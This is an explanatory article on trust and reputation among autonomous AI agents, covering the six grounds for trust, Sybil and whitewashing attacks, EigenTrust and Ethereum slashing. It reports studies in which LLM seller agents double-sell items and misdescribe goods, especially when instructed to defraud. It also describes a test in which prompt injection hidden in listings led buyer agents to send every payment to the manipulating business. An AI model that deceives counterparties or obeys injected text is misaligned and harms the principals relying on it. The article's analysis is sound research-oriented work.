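# Trust and reputation among autonomous agents, and why they do not prevent collective misbehaviour

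## What it means for one agent to trust another

An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. The idea that such programs might find one another on a network and do business there dates from the 1990s. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) attributes its slow start to the agents' lack of the general reasoning that useful applications required. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, supplied much of what was missing. Companies then began to write common rules for agents from different organisations. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), of April 2025, standardises how agents discover and message one another, and Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have worked on protocols for payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li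 and colleagues, 2026) observes that a communication protocol does not determine whether either agent should believe the other.

Suppose a buyer's agent has permission to spend $250 on a second-hand phone. It finds one for $200, listed as "like new" by a seller's agent it has never dealt with, and neither principal is watching. The buyer's agent can ask questions, request photographs and look at the seller's profile, but if the phone comes by post, it cannot inspect the phone before agreeing to the deal.

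*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates markets on similar terms, each with 100 agents and stock from a public sample of eBay items. A seller's agent could list a phone in "good" condition as "like new". It could also promise its only phone to one buyer at $200 and to another at $210, because the platform did not reserve the item when a seller accepted an offer.

### Reliance under risk

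The buyer's agent has to act before it knows how the deal will turn out, and most definitions of trust start from that position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, whoever trusts accepts some vulnerability, at least to the other party failing to do what the truster depends on it to do. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes dependence on another autonomous agent as a gamble, since an agent can wait for the outcome it needs but cannot demand it. One agent therefore trusts another with a task when it acts expecting the other to do it, and its own principal stands to lose if the other does not.

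Trust is specific to a task. Philosophers commonly treat it as a three-part relation between what *The Topology of Communities of Trust* calls the trustor, the trustee and the field of trust, which it illustrates with the loan of car keys. A person may lend a friend the car but not want that friend to do their tax return. Likewise, a thousand sound restaurant bookings give an agent no track record in dealing with second-hand phones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, which is an agent's public, verifiable history, from trust, which is a private threshold that the delegating party sets for the task. A well-regarded agent can therefore fall short of the threshold for a risky task.

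Trust also involves two separate expectations, that the other agent is competent to do the task and that it is willing to. In the simulated market, Wang and colleagues first gave their agents ordinary instructions to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully. All five models tested still tried to promise one item to several buyers, 71 times in total. No principal had asked for that, and it looks like poor bookkeeping. The researchers then told the same agents to get money out of other traders, for instance by listing goods they did not have. The share of sellers' agreed deals that went through with the item missing or its condition overstated rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but for GPT-5.5 only from 13.1% to 16.2%. A buyer's agent cannot see the seller's instructions, and it usually cannot see which model is following them.

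Here, "willing" refers only to what an agent's training and instructions will lead it to do. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, hold that trusting an agent means assuming something about its motives or integrity, not only about the regularity of its output. Philosophers disagree about how much the motive matters, but the dispute changes little for a buyer's agent, which has no access to the other agent's motives.

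### Six grounds for trusting a stranger

Hu and Rong compared the protocols that companies and developers had proposed for agents and sorted the grounds for trust in them into six.

A *brief* is a credential, a signed statement that the agent has a certain identity, ability or approval, like the licence displayed in a taxi. Anyone can verify the signature, but the agent may have started behaving badly after the credential was issued.

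A *claim* is an agent's description of itself. A2A puts this description in a file called an AgentCard. Agents need claims to find one another, but a claim alone is a weak basis for trust because nobody has verified it.

A *proof* is cryptographic or hardware evidence that a stated computation or action took place. A grocer offers similar evidence by weighing fruit where the customer can read the scale. A proof does not show that the action was harmless, since an agent can prove that it carried out a harmful instruction exactly as given.

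A *stake* is a deposit that an agent loses, in part or whole, after a proven fault. A stake works only if the agent minds losing the money and someone can prove the fault. The public ledger Ethereum relies on such deposits.

*Reputation* is a score or record built from reports of an agent's past dealings, like a restaurant's reviews. Computing a fair score when some reporters lie is a separate problem.

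A *constraint* is a technical limit on what the agent can do, whatever it intends. Some cars come with a valet key that starts the engine but doesn't open the boot. Hu and Rong call constraint "a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it", which is fair, since an owner who hands over a valet key has not judged whether the valet is honest.

| Ground | What it checks | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
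| Brief | Whether an issuer vouches for the agent's identity or ability | Before the deal |
| Claim | Nothing; it tells others what the agent offers | Before the deal |
| Proof | Whether a stated computation or action took place | During the deal, or after the work and before acceptance |
| Stake | Whether the agent has something to lose | Deposit before the deal, penalty after it |
| Reputation | How the agent's earlier partners fared | Before the deal, with a new report after it |
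| Constraint | Whether an action falls within fixed limits | During the deal |

The right-hand column matters most where harm is hard to undo. A constraint can block a bad payment, and a demand for proof can delay one. Stake and reputation work through later consequences for the agent, so they deter an agent that expects to keep trading but do little to stop one that plans a single large fraud. Hu and Rong call it "reputation milking" when an agent behaves well on small deals and defects on a big one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a milder tactic, in which an agent builds a misleadingly good record by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs.

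Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and they propose matching the checks to the danger. Claims and credentials would be enough for looking things up. Small reversible payments would require signed authorisation and a modest bond, and expensive actions would require proofs and larger deposits. A human would have to approve any action that puts lives at risk. Reputation could influence which agent gets the work but would never exempt an agent from the other checks. Hu and Rong compare the designs by reasoning and report no measurements, and each mechanism still needs to be tested separately.

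### Cheap identities

Reputation depends on each name belonging to one party and on that party keeping it. Both conditions are hard to guarantee among strangers on a network.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating many identities. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store files or do work for one another without a central server. These systems guard against a bad machine by giving the same job to several machines, but this fails if they are all one machine under different names. In a market for agents, the attacker can use the extra identities to post good reviews of itself or many bad reviews of a rival. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated Sybil behaviour among most of the reviewers in a live registry of agents.

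Douceur also proved that little can be done about it without a trusted authority that ties each identity to one party. The obvious test is to make every newcomer perform a demanding piece of work, but an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system has to admit can still pass as ρ participants. Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If they take it in turn, the attacker can reuse the same computing power for any number of identities. Requiring introductions by existing members doesn't prevent the attack either. Douceur showed that if the system admits anyone for whom *q* members vouch, *q* dishonest members can bring in as many invented ones as they please.

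In whitewashing, an agent drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one, so it needs only one identity at a time. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed the problem for the early internet, where a new identity cost almost nothing. If a fraud brings in *g*, a new identity costs *c*, and a newcomer loses *d* through worse terms until it has built up a record, then fraud followed by a change of name is profitable whenever *g* is greater than *c* + *d*. A community can protect itself by making *d* large. Friedman and Resnick found that a good deal of cooperation survives under a convention where newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members.

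Honest newcomers face the same initial distrust, because they have no record and nobody can tell them apart from a cheat who returns under a new identity and appears to have none either. Friedman and Resnick regard this as an inherent social harm of identities that are easy to replace. A newcomer can offer a credential or a deposit in place of a history, but a credential depends on an issuer and a deposit favours agents with rich principals. Very simple systems may have to begin with a guess. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* suggests starting with even odds of good faith and adjusting that estimate with experience.

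### What language models change

The problems with identities are older than language models and would trouble any trading program. Two further difficulties come from the models.

A language-model agent takes its instructions as text, and it also reads text from strangers, such as listings, messages and web pages. Prompt injection means planting instructions in the strangers' text so that the agent follows them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other kinds of manipulation in a simulated market where customers' agents chose among restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses put invented awards or customer reviews in their descriptions. Others added a passage disguised as a system instruction to choose them, or a false warning that their competitors were under investigation. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and the small model Qwen3-4B, the injected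 instructions often led agents to send every payment to the manipulating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of the tactics. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment is better evidence that this type of weakness exists than of how common it is now.

The invented awards and reviews also had some influence on the two smaller models. This matters for the six grounds because a fake award in a seller's description is a claim made to look like a brief, and a made-up review there is a claim made to look like reputation. The buyer's agent can tell such claims from a real brief or reputation only if it checks with the issuer or the rating system and ignores what the seller has written about them.

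Injection makes a good record less reliable as a basis for trust, even when the record is accurate. A score summarises how an agent behaved on the texts it has read so far, and the next message may contain text that makes it defect. Hu and Rong describe a slower route, in which a counterpart nudges an agent over a long conversation until it drifts from its original goal. In both cases the agent that defects has the same name, credentials and history as the one that earned the trust.

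The other difficulty is that thousands of agents may run on one model and share its faults, even if they have different names, principals and ratings. In each market Wang and colleagues ran, all 100 agents used the same model, though each had its own persona and stock. The typical failure differed between markets. Sellers on GPT-5.5 most often promised the same item twice. Agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to confirm deals too early, while those on GPT-5.4-mini mishandled personal information or tried to take business off the platform. The researchers ran each market once, with separately drawn stock, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Still, a buyer who switched sellers within one of these markets would have found the new seller less different than its name suggested.

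### One counterparty and a whole population

The buyer's agent uses all six grounds for bilateral verification, which here means any check that one agent makes on one counterparty, whether on its identity, record, bond, proof or permissions. Even an excellent check can miss what happens outside that pair. In one of the simulated markets, a seller running on GPT-5.5 had a single tablet and promised it to two buyers. Either buyer could have confirmed that the seller owned the tablet, but only someone who saw both deals could have found the conflict between them.

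Unlike the wrongdoing of that single seller, aggregate misbehaviour is harm done by many agents together, whether or not any one of them breaks a rule. For example, a thousand agents might manage savings for a thousand different people, all with valid credentials and clean records, and all within their spending limits. If they read the same news item, reach the same conclusion and sell the same share in the same minute, the price collapses, even though every check that any of them made on its trading partner was sound. Another case would be sellers' agents that each learn to keep prices high with no agreement among them.

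When one agent verifies another, it gathers information about that one agent, but collective misbehaviour depends on what many agents do at once. It is not yet clear how far pairwise verification can limit collective misbehaviour when agents do it well, or which controls have to act on the whole population.

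## Reputation: the EigenTrust algorithm

The basic idea of a reputation system is that the two parties to a deal rate each other afterwards (Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd, 2007). The prospect of a rating gives each party a reason to behave well. The reliability of the resulting score depends on how the system combines the ratings and who can submit them.

### Counting good and bad reports

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score with a basis in statistics. If an agent has *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, its score is

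(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A seller with seven good reports and one bad one scores (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8, which estimates the chance that its next deal will go well. Adding 1 to the good reports and 2 to the total has the same effect as starting every agent with one good and one bad report. A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5, and one good report raises its score only to 0.67.

The beta score is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the reports. The score is the average of that curve, so it doesn't show how wide the curve is. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014) point out in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* that a single probability cannot distinguish one good outcome in two deals from 100 in 200. The beta score is exactly 0.5 for both, but the standard deviation of the curve is about 0.22 after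 two deals and 0.035 after 200. A careful buyer's agent would check the number of reports as well as the score.

Jøsang and Ismail added two refinements. The system can reduce the weight of old reports every time a new one arrives, because an agent's behaviour may change. If each new report halves the weight of all earlier ones, seven good reports followed by a bad one give a score of about 0.5 instead of 0.8. The system can also give more weight to reports on expensive deals. This defends against reputation milking, because a record of trivial sales then adds little to an agent's score.

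The formula, however, treats every report as honest and independent of the others. Jøsang and Ismail describe a case on the auction site eBay in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805, and the buyer became suspicious only just before paying. Two of the three had good ratings, built up through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. With the beta formula, 18 good reports and no bad ones give a score of 0.95, and accomplices can supply those reports without selling anything to a stranger.

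One remedy is to give less weight to reports from agents with poor reputations, and Jøsang and Ismail include a rule for doing so. But the reporters' reputations also depend on reports from other agents, whose reputations are equally uncertain. EigenTrust calculates all the reputation scores at once.

### From local ratings to one global score

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a method for file-sharing networks such as Gnutella, where ordinary computers, or peers, download files directly from one another. Some peers answered almost any request with a decoy file that did not work or contained a virus. Kamvar and colleagues chose to identify bad peers rather than bad files, because one bad peer can produce any number of bad files.

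The calculation starts from local ratings. Each peer rates every other peer by the number of satisfactory downloads it has had from them minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. For example, a peer that has had ten good files and two bad ones from Ann, two good files from Ben, and one good file and four bad ones from Carl rates Ann 8, Ben 2 and Carl −3.

The algorithm then normalises the ratings by replacing negative ones with zero and dividing each by the total, so 8, 2 and −3 become 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Every peer now has one unit of trust to share out. Without this step, a dishonest peer could outweigh everyone else's ratings by giving its friend a million. Normalisation loses some information, though. Carl, who sent four bad files, gets the same zero as a peer that nobody has tried. The shares are also relative, so a peer that has met only mediocre partners still gives them its whole unit.

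Next, each peer asks the peers it trusts for their ratings and weights the answers by how much it trusts them. If *c*ᵢⱼ is the normalised rating that peer *i* gives peer *j*, then *i*'s trust in a third peer *k* is the sum of *c*ᵢⱼ × *c*ⱼₖ over every peer *j*. Each repetition adds the opinions of peers one step further removed. Under conditions that the full algorithm guarantees, the scores converge to the same list whichever peer starts. This list is the principal eigenvector of the matrix of ratings, which gives the algorithm its name.

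Kamvar and colleagues also describe the scores using a random walk, similar to the one behind Google's PageRank for web pages. A walker moves from peer to peer, choosing each next stop according to the ratings given by its current peer. If that peer gives Ann 0.8 and Ben 0.2, the walker goes to Ann four times in five. A peer's global score is the share of time the walker spends there.

A group of colluders can trap this walker by rating only each other. The algorithm therefore uses a few pre-trusted peers, for example the network's designers and earliest users, who have little motive to wreck it. The full rule is

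**t** = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ**t** + *a***p**.

Here **t** is the list of scores, *C* is the table of normalised ratings (the raised T means that rows and columns change places), and **p** divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers. At any step, *a* is the chance that the walker ignores the ratings and jumps to a pre-trusted peer. If a peer has given nobody a positive rating, the algorithm also divides that peer's unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers.

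A peer that calculated its own score could lie about it. In the secure version, several other peers calculate the score. A hash function, which scrambles the peer's identifier in a fixed way, determines which ones, so a peer can't choose who scores it. A majority vote settles any disagreement among them.

### Two honest peers and two colluders

A network of four peers is small enough to work through by hand. A is honest and pre-trusted, and it rates only B. B is honest too, but it has had a good file from the colluder M1, so it splits its trust equally between A and M1. M1 and its partner M2 rate only each other. Writing each peer's name for its score, the rule becomes four equations:

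- A = (1 − *a*) × B/2 + *a*
- B = (1 − *a*) × A
- M1 = (1 − *a*) × (B/2 + M2)
- M2 = (1 − *a*) × M1

With *a* = 0.2, the second equation gives B = 0.8A, and putting that into the first gives A = 0.32A + 0.2. So A scores 0.2/0.68, about 29.4%, and B scores 23.5%. The scores always add up to 100%, which leaves about 47% for the colluders.

| Chance of a jump, *a* | A | B | M1 | M2 | Colluders together |
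|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | shifts back and forth | shifts back and forth | 100% |
| 0.2 | 29.4% | 23.5% | 26.1% | 20.9% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 14.3% |

When *a* is zero, the walker goes from A to B, and from B it has an even chance of stepping to M1. No rating leads from M1 or M2 back to the honest pair, so once the walker reaches M1 it never returns. Every visit to B halves the chance that the walker is still among honest peers, and after ten visits that chance is below one in a thousand. In the long run the colluders have all the trust, although they have given good ratings only to each other.

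Jumps shorten the walker's stay with the colluders, which lasts five steps on average when *a* is 0.2 and two when *a* is 0.5. They also make the walker less likely to reach the colluders, because getting from A to M1 takes two steps without a jump, and the walker must choose M1 at B. The chance of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32% when *a* is 0.2 and 12.5% when *a* is 0.5. Solving the equations for any *a* gives the colluders a combined share of (1 − *a*)² / (2 − (1 − *a*)²).

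All of the colluders' trust comes from B's one misplaced rating. If B had rated only A, the colluders would have scored zero, however highly they rated each other.

When *a* is 0.2, the colluder M1 outranks the honest B, which is a good reason to raise *a*. But as *a* approaches 1, A gets almost all the trust whatever B has done, and the ratings have almost no effect. Kamvar and colleagues define *a* only as some constant less than 1.

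The choice of pre-trusted peers matters even more. If M1 were pre-trusted instead of A, the colluders would have all the trust at every value of *a* above zero. Kamvar and colleagues warn that pre-trusted peers must not belong to a malicious group. They suggest appointing very few, but leave open how to choose them. EigenTrust therefore computes scores for a whole network from the trust that somebody has granted to a few peers in advance.

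### How it performed in simulation

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated file-sharing network. Most runs had about 60 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious ones. The researchers gave the malicious peers some advantages. Malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected peers on arrival and answered many more requests than the pre-trusted peers did. Good peers mistakenly sent out a bad file 5% of the time.

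When every peer downloaded from the highest-scoring source that answered, a popular peer got more requests, hence more good ratings, and hence still more requests. In a network of 20 honest peers, one was on course to serve virtually every request it could answer, and it was a different one in each run of the experiment. The researchers therefore had peers choose sources at random, with chances in proportion to the scores, and the busiest peer's share fell to 8%. They also reserved a 10% chance for sources with a score of zero so that newcomers could build up a record.

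In the main test of collusion, the malicious peers always sent bad files and praised one another in a chain. When 40% of peers were malicious, about 87% of downloads were bad if peers picked sources at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Much of that 10% came from honest peers sending bad files by mistake. The algorithm did about as well against colluders as against malicious peers that acted alone, but only because of the pre-trusted peers. Without them, collusion greatly raised the attackers' scores.

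The tests ran up to 70% malicious peers, but the results depend on the scores being calculated correctly. The secure version relies on majority votes, and Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group with more than 40% of the network could sway them. The results for larger groups therefore show what the formula can do when the scores are calculated honestly, which an open network could not count on.

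Attackers did better when they behaved well some of the time. In a network of 53 good and 20 malicious peers, the colluders did the most damage when they sent good files half the time, which made 28% of downloads bad. The drawback for the attackers was that they had to supply real files to people they wanted to harm.

Malicious peers needed fewer good uploads when they divided the work. Some acted as spies that sent only good files, earned honest ratings and passed all their trust to partners that sent only bad ones. With spies, the attackers needed about 400 good uploads to achieve 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed good and bad files. Nobody could identify the spies from their own uploads, because those were all good. EigenTrust uses the same score for a peer's files and for its opinions, so the spies' good uploads also gave weight to their recommendations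 of malicious partners.

Kamvar and colleagues say their method does not address a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred uploads and the genuine file otherwise. After a hundred uploads, its beta score would be 100/102, or 0.98. One bad song in a hundred is a small nuisance, but an agent that handles payments could do serious damage with one dishonest transfer in a hundred.

These simulations are good evidence that pre-trusted peers can break up a closed ring of colluders. They are weaker evidence about clever opponents, because the attackers followed scripts written by the algorithm's designers. Downloaders in the simulations could also tell at once whether a file was genuine, whereas a buyer who receives a scratched phone sold as "like new" may find it harder to decide how to rate the seller.

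### Invented identities

The attackers in these simulations had a fixed number of identities. Kamvar and colleagues discussed a Sybil attack but did not simulate one. They conceded that an attacker could exploit the 10% chance for newcomers by filling the pool of unknown peers with invented ones, each of which would send a bad file and then be replaced. Honest newcomers would be so outnumbered that hardly anyone would ever choose them.

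EigenTrust limits what a peer can gain from invented identities that praise each other, but it does not remove the gain. In the example with four peers, M2 may be a second name for M1. If M1 had no such partner and rated nobody, its unit of trust would go to A, and with *a* at 0.2 it would score 15.1%. By inventing M2 and trading ratings with it, M1 raises its own score to 26.1% and gains a second identity with 20.9%. A thousand more invented identities would not raise the combined 47.1%, because no more trust would come in from B.

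A reputation function is Sybil-proof if no agent can improve its standing by inventing identities. A function that depends only on the pattern of ratings, and treats no identity as special, cannot be Sybil-proof. An attacker can copy the entire network by inventing one identity for each real agent and reproducing the ratings among them. The copy of the most respected agent then has the same position in the copied network as the original has in the real one, so the function has to give both the same score.

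The solution is to calculate reputation from a particular starting point. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* credits Cheng and Friedman (2005) with showing that certain asymmetric functions, which treat identities differently, are Sybil-proof. For example, a function can treat ratings as pipes of limited width and score a seller by how much could flow to it from the agent asking. The flow must first pass through ratings that honest agents gave, and the seller cannot widen those pipes by inventing identities. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, regards full personalisation of this kind as necessary for a Sybil-proof system.

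Personal scores also have drawbacks. Each seller no longer has a single public score, and a buyer learns nothing about a seller if no chain of past partners connects them. Strangers' agents will often lack such a chain. The designers of an open feedback registry, such as the one the ERC-8004 standard defines for agents on Ethereum, have to decide whose ratings to start from or leave that choice to each reader.

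Researchers also disagree on whether an attack has succeeded if the attacker's invented identities receive more from the network only for a while, or only by doing some real work. Seuken and Parkes (2011) showed that no reputation mechanism with three particular properties can prevent Sybil attacks that bring the attacker a large benefit. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this no longer holds under a stricter definition of benefit, and it proposes requirements that are enough to make a mechanism resistant.

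All these functions assume that honest agents rate only what they have seen. Douceur proved that even truthful testimony can fail to keep out invented identities. Suppose a network has 1,000 honest members, and each newcomer must solve a puzzle hard enough to occupy a whole computer. Members vouch for any newcomer they see solve the puzzle, and the network admits anyone for whom ten members vouch. An attacker with one ordinary computer divides the honest members into 100 groups of ten and approaches one group at a time, using a different name for each. Its computer is free again after every puzzle, so it passes all 100 tests and gets 100 names admitted.

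No member in this example has lied or been careless, but none sees more than one of the tests. Douceur considers it impractical to run all the tests at once across a large network.

Kamvar and colleagues suggested a different defence, requiring new members to pass a captcha, a puzzle that people can solve and computers cannot. This was reasonable for a network of human users, but a market for autonomous agents cannot use it in the same way because its legitimate members are computers. It would have to test the agents' principals instead or charge money for entry.

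### What a new name costs everyone else

Friedman and Resnick used a repeated game to study whitewashing, in which a player with a bad record takes a new name. In each round the system pairs players at random, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Every player can look up the complete history of a partner's current name.

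When names are permanent, full cooperation can last if players cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains one extra point in that round, but their next partner will not cooperate. The rule fails when players can freely change names, because a cheater can take a new name after each round and meet another trusting partner. This earns 2 points per round, compared with 1 for honesty.

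In theory, a harsher rule would restore cooperation. Under this rule, if anyone ever cheats, everyone cheats from then on, so nobody gains by cheating first. However, one malicious player or one typing error would end all cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick proved that, with even a small rate of malice or error in a large population, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than the convention in which newcomers pay their dues. A community that wants to treat newcomers better must therefore make names harder to replace.

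A community could charge an entry fee, but a fee keeps out people who would gain only a little from taking part. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A certificate provider gives each person a single pseudonym for each community, and encryption prevents anyone from linking it to the person's real name. Members keep their privacy but cannot escape their past behaviour by taking a new pseudonym. For autonomous agents, the provider would have to issue one identifier to each principal, since a principal can start another copy of a program at any time. Reputation would then depend on a signed credential.

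### Ratings in real markets

Friedman and Resnick assumed that the public history was complete and accurate, but recognised that real reports may not be. On eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users to give negative feedback when a trader deserved it, apparently because fear of retaliation discouraged them. One user told them that after a mishap with a purchase, the seller sent him a cheque for more than the item's price and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

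These anecdotes come from the early years of online auctions and don't show how often this happened, but the effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose a seller has let down three of its ten buyers. If all ten report honestly, its beta score is 8/12, or 0.67. The score rises to 0.8 if two of the unhappy buyers keep quiet for fear of retaliation, and to 0.89 if the seller also pays off the third, even though all the remaining reports are true.

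Prices on eBay are consistent with this. Friedman and Resnick cite two studies suggesting that negative comments lowered selling prices, at least for some kinds of goods, while positive comments had no clear effect. A plausible reason is that buyers had learned to expect praise and paid attention only to complaints. A platform can give people less reason to stay silent by hiding both ratings until both sides have submitted them, but a seller could still pay for a good report.

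Markets for AI agents are too new to have a comparable history, but data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how few people may own a large number of accounts. Agents on Moltbook post, comment, vote and collect a reputation score called karma. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes a flaw that left the site's database open in early 2026. The site had announced 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register new agents, and it couldn't tell an agent from a person with a script. A few days later the site's own count had passed 1.6 million, according to Fortune (2026), but Fortune took the number of owners from Wiz, so it doesn't independently confirm that number.

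Despite this average, a few owners may have registered most of the agents, and many of the accounts may have done nothing. Owning 88 agents is not misconduct, but it becomes a problem when a score counts each account as a separate opinion. If an owner with 88 agents had each of them file one good report on a friend's agent, the friend's agent would see its beta score rise from 0.5 to 0.99.

Wiz also found that outsiders could take over any agent's account and alter posts on the site, and concluded that this put the integrity of votes and karma in question while the database was open. One record in its report is for an agent with 502,223 points of karma and 18 followers. The record does not show how the agent got its points, which another agent would need to know before relying on them.

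### One agent's past

Better identities and more honest reports would make scores more accurate, but each score would still describe only one agent. Suppose that 100 sellers each have seven good reports and one bad one, so each scores 0.8. If their failures fell on different days, a buyer could always turn to another seller when one failed. If all 100 failed on the same day, because they ran on the same language model and it misread the same message, nobody could buy a phone that day. The values of *r* and *s*, and therefore the scores, are the same in both cases. EigenTrust cannot distinguish the two cases either, because its local ratings are running totals.

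The difference also affects future deals. If two of these sellers fail independently, the chance that both will fail in their next deal is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always fail together, it is 20%. A buyer's agent that splits an order between them for safety gets much less protection in the second case, and it could not tell this from either seller's record.

Designers of reputation systems already know a related problem, which *MITRA* (Staab and Muller, 2010) calls "correlated evidence". When several reports rest on the same events, a system that adds them up counts the same evidence more than once. In that case the reports overlap, whereas here the agents themselves have something in common. *MITRA* also allows a group to be judged as a whole, so that experience with one employee of a company counts as some evidence about the others. A market could likewise keep a score for each underlying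 model as well as for each seller. This would help buyers notice a fault that had already appeared in several sellers, but the score would still be an average of past deals, and buyers could not learn from it how many sellers were likely to fail at once.

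## Stake: how Ethereum punishes faults

A newcomer with no history can still offer a deposit. Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, has accepted deposits from strangers since 2020 and takes part or all of the money after a proven fault. The size of the penalty depends on how many others commit a fault at about the same time, a factor that neither the beta score nor EigenTrust uses.

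### What stakers deposit and sign

Ethereum's ledger is a chain of blocks, each containing a batch of transactions. No central office chooses the next block, so the participants vote, and a vote among strangers is open to a Sybil attack. Proof of stake counters this by requiring each staker to deposit at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and weighting its votes in proportion to the deposit. Splitting 320 ETH among ten names therefore adds no voting weight. CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush* put total deposits in spring 2026 at about 38.6 million ETH, held by more than 900,000 stakers.

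Every 12 seconds, the protocol picks a staker at random to propose a block and sign it. Each staker also signs one vote per epoch, a period of 32 such turns, or 6.4 minutes. In the vote, the staker names the block it considers the newest and links two checkpoints, which are blocks at the boundaries between epochs. The earlier checkpoint, the source, already has enough support, and the staker wants to approve the later one, the target. When votes worth two-thirds of all deposits link a source to the next checkpoint, Ethereum treats the source as final.

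Ethereum slashes a staker, taking part of its deposit and expelling it, only for contradicting itself. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's online handbook, lists the contradictions that count:

- proposing two different blocks for the same turn
- signing two different votes for the same target
- signing one vote that "surrounds" another, for example a vote from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 5 as well as one from 3 to 4

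The last of these matters because a staker could otherwise help finalize checkpoint 3 and then support a rival chain that leaves it out.

The evidence is a pair of messages signed with the same key. Any computer can verify both signatures and check that the messages conflict, regardless of what the staker intended. The proposer who puts the evidence in a block receives a small reward. The rules also allow a separate payment to whoever found the contradiction, but Ethereum does not use it, because a proposer could copy the finder's report and claim the money. Edgington notes that volunteers have so far been enough, since a single honest observer can report every case.

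### What the deposit does not cover

These rules protect the record of transactions. If a buyer's agent pays $200 for a phone on Ethereum, the stakers' deposits give it reason to expect that nobody will erase or reverse the payment. The deposits offer no assurance about the phone, because the seller's agent need not be a staker and a payment for a phone that doesn't exist is still a valid transaction.

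Even a serious staking fault can fall outside Ethereum's slashing rules. Jones (2026) reported in *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident* that the wallet provider MetaMask was withdrawing thousands of stakers after their rewards went to an unexpected address. Somebody lost income, but the fault is not a ground for slashing because it involved no contradictory votes or blocks.

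### The penalties for a contradiction

Under Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification for a 2025 upgrade, a slashed staker now immediately loses 1/4,096 of its deposit, or about 0.0078 ETH out of 32. According to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, this initial penalty used to be much larger, at 0.25 ETH in the system's first period, then 0.5 and then 1 ETH.

Electra also raised the maximum deposit that counts for one staker from 32 to 2,048 ETH. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, written for that change, points out that the initial penalty grows in proportion to the deposit. A staker with 2,048 ETH would have immediately lost 64 ETH for a single mistake at the old rate of 1/32, but loses 0.5 ETH at the new rate. Edgington had argued for abolishing the initial penalty because it mostly hit small stakers who had set up their machines badly.

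The staker must then leave, but it cannot withdraw the rest of its money for about 36 days. During that time it pays the penalties for missing votes, which Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts at about 0.05 ETH.

Halfway through the wait comes the correlation penalty. If *B* is the staker's deposit, *T* is the total of all deposits, and *S* is the total belonging to stakers slashed in the 18 days before and the 18 days after this one, the penalty is

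*B* × 3*S*/*T*, up to a maximum of *B*.

For a deposit of 32 ETH, with 38.6 million ETH staked in total, this gives:

| Deposits slashed in the same window | Correlation penalty |
|---|---|
| This one only | 0.00008 ETH |
| 0.1% of the total | 0.096 ETH |
| 1% of the total | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% of the total | 9.6 ETH |
| One third of the total or more | 32 ETH, the whole deposit |

A staker that makes an error alone therefore loses about 0.06 ETH in total, mostly for missed votes. The same error costs about 1 ETH if stakers with 1% of the total stake make it within the window.

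Before Electra, that 1% event would have carried no correlation penalty. The older code rounded the penalty down to a whole number of ETH, so 0.96 ETH became zero. Stakers paid a correlation penalty only once slashing reached 1/96 of the total, or about 1.04%. Edgington thought this rounding was probably good because it spared stakers involved in small incidents. The new calculation has no such threshold, but the penalty for small incidents is tiny.

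### Why joint faults cost more

According to eth2book, the aim was to punish a one-off error lightly and to impose the maximum penalty for a mass event that might be an attack. A single staker who signs two conflicting votes can barely affect the ledger. To finalize two conflicting versions of the ledger, an attacker needs votes worth two-thirds of all deposits for each version. That adds up to four-thirds, so stakers with at least one-third of the deposits must have voted for both.

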